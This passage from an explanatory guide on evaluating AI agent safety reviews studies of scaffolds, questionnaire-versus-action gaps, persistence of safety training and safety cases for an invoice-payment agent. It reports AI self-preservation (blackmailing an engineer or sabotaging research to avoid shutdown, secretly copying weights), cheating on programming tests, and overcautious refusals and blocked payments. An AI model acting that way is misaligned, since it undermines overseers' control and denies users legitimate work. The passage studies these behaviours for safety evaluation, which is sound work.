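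One scaffold, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. Another adds a critic that reviews the first answer. The last, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers.

Gringras set a margin of two percentage points before collecting the data. A scaffold counted as equivalent to direct questioning only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within that margin. This test is stricter than failing to find a difference, which may happen only because the sample was small.

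With direct questioning, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered the average by 0.8 points, within the margin, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Some individual results changed much more than these averages. For single sets of questions, only 4 of 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test. The critic made models more likely to say that a passage didn't contain the answer. On bias questions where the passage did contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Map-reduce hardly changed the average tendency to agree with users, but it made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

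Some of the loss under map-reduce may come from the form of the questions. Most were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a separate experiment with matched questions, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended versions raised safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. However, software scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so the scoring method may explain part of the difference.

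Gringras then restored the missing options for 200 questions. Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of what it had lost under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Restoring the options also changed the instructions to each call, and Gringras concludes that the data can't separate a format effect from a real decline in safety.

The wording of a scaffold's prompts can matter more than the number of calls. In another experiment, questions about bias went through the same four calls with increasingly stern instructions to look for bias. The mildest instructions moved scores by less than four points, while the sternest lowered every model's score by between 2.3 and 22 points, mainly on questions that the accompanying passage did answer. An invoice agent given stern warnings about fraud might similarly hold back many genuine payments, so the firm should repeat its tests even after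 rewriting one paragraph of instructions.

### Answers to questions and actions at work

The models in Gringras's study were still answering questions when they worked inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent will do.

They distinguish four kinds of safety assessment, based on whether an assessment covers what a system can do or what it tends to do, and whether it covers behaviour or internal workings. They focus on behavioural tendencies because they think people don't yet understand models' internals well enough for rigorous safety assessments. Questionnaires measure these tendencies indirectly, by briefly describing a situation and asking a model what it would do or what would be right.

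To apply a model's questionnaire answers to an agent, one must assume that they still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold and when the situations are real rather than described. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly challenge the first assumption. Compared with a model answering a questionnaire, an agent receives more and messier information, can take many more actions, responds to feedback over many steps, and uses memory and planning prompts. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to infer this from an email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would offer it copying as an option.

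They also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and the question open. The small average effects of ReAct and the critic don't settle it either, because that study only compared questionnaires with each other.

The firm should put a forged letter announcing a new account in a test mailbox among a month of ordinary mail, connect the agent's usual tools to a simulated bank, and see where the money goes. This is better than relying on asking the agent whether it would trust such a letter, because it will probably give the right answer even if it would act on the letter in practice.

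### Whether trained good behaviour lasts

Developers keep training their models after testing them. If good behaviour usually survived further training, an old test result would still be some evidence about the new version.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected later training to undo much of the earlier safety training. The experiments tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed a dose and entered it. After training on pairs of runs in which one run was safer than the other, it asked the user for the dose.

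Plaut then trained the safer models to be more helpful, without regard to safety, and calculated

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Here S_both is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, S_safe is the score after safety training alone, and S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone. A persistence of 0 means that the helpfulness training removed the whole safety gain, and 1 means that it had no effect on the gain. The average persistence was 0.84. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the safety training.

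The models that became safer generally became less helpful. The study covers one training method and one set of tasks, and none of the four models was close to the leading ones. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

Good behaviour may also spread to tasks that training didn't cover. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and scored 9.1 points higher on average across all 53.

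In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of cheating. Rewarding general helpfulness on the main experiment's conversations produced no significant gain, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the effect.

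Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the model had merely become better at recognising tests. It did better than the comparison model on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. It also refused more requests, 23.9% compared with 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday chats. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the model still scored higher on most evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

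Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that how broadly a model improves depends heavily on its training data. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional workplaces where an AI could sabotage research or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on thousands of similar scenarios, with responses that explained the ethical choice, reduced this to about 3% but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Such training can leave a developer worse informed, because it removes the misbehaviour the developer can see without fixing the wider problem.

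A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on the original tests and better on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues give another reason to doubt Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean score. That model had trained on scenarios like the tests, and it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The results for training on documents conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, improved behaviour and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt with 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing to behave well. The effect largely disappeared after training on reasoning tasks, and the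 model did no better on tests of agents than a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly.

The documents differed, but so did the training that followed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's used mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The invoice agent's monthly score is closer to OpenAI's setup, since it rewards correct payments and not honest notes. Its developer therefore shouldn't assume that earlier good behaviour will last, though Plaut's result gives some reason to hope it will.

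### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. It divides a main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each one. The firm's main claim could be "No forged letter causes a payment to a fraudster's account." It would follow from three smaller claims:

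- Every payment passes through the scaffold's register check. The evidence is the scaffold's code and the bank's list of everyone and everything that can log in.
- Only clerks can add accounts to the register. The evidence is the register's permissions and its record of changes.
- Clerks never add a fraudster's account. The evidence is their record of phone checks and their results on planted forgeries.

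The argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so its weakest point is the clerks. The firm also shouldn't be more confident in the conclusion than the supporting claims allow. If it is 95% sure of each of the three claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%.

The claim that the agent's notes give clerks clear warnings needs a different argument, because no software enforces it. The developer could show from its training records that quick approvals never earned the agent a reward, and then have accountants judge a sample of notes. Neither kind of evidence would be enough alone.

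A safety case can be convincing and still leave out an important danger, especially if its author wants to sell the system. The case about forged letters, for example, doesn't cover false bills from registered suppliers. An independent reviewer should therefore look for omitted harms as well as weak evidence.

Writing the argument down also makes it easier to see what a change affects. A developer who changes the reward or the architecture will normally have to train new weights, so the checks for new weights also apply. The table covers only changes that don't alter the code for the scaffold's checks.

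| Change | Enforcement by software | Calculation | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Still holds | Depth limit still holds; check the new training records, including how the developer chose between versions | Repeat |
| New tools | Check for ways around the payment rules and new places to store information | Redo any proof about what outside mail can influence | Repeat with the new tools connected |
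| New architecture | Still holds if the agent can act only through the scaffold | Recalculate the depth limit | Repeat, including tests of whether people can follow the reasoning |
| New reward | Still holds, but look for harmful actions that the rules allow and the reward now encourages | Depth limit still holds; check which later events affect the reward | Repeat, and add tests for behaviour the new reward might encourage |
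| New instructions in the scaffold | Still holds | Still holds unless the instructions change what the model reads or how its calls connect | Repeat |
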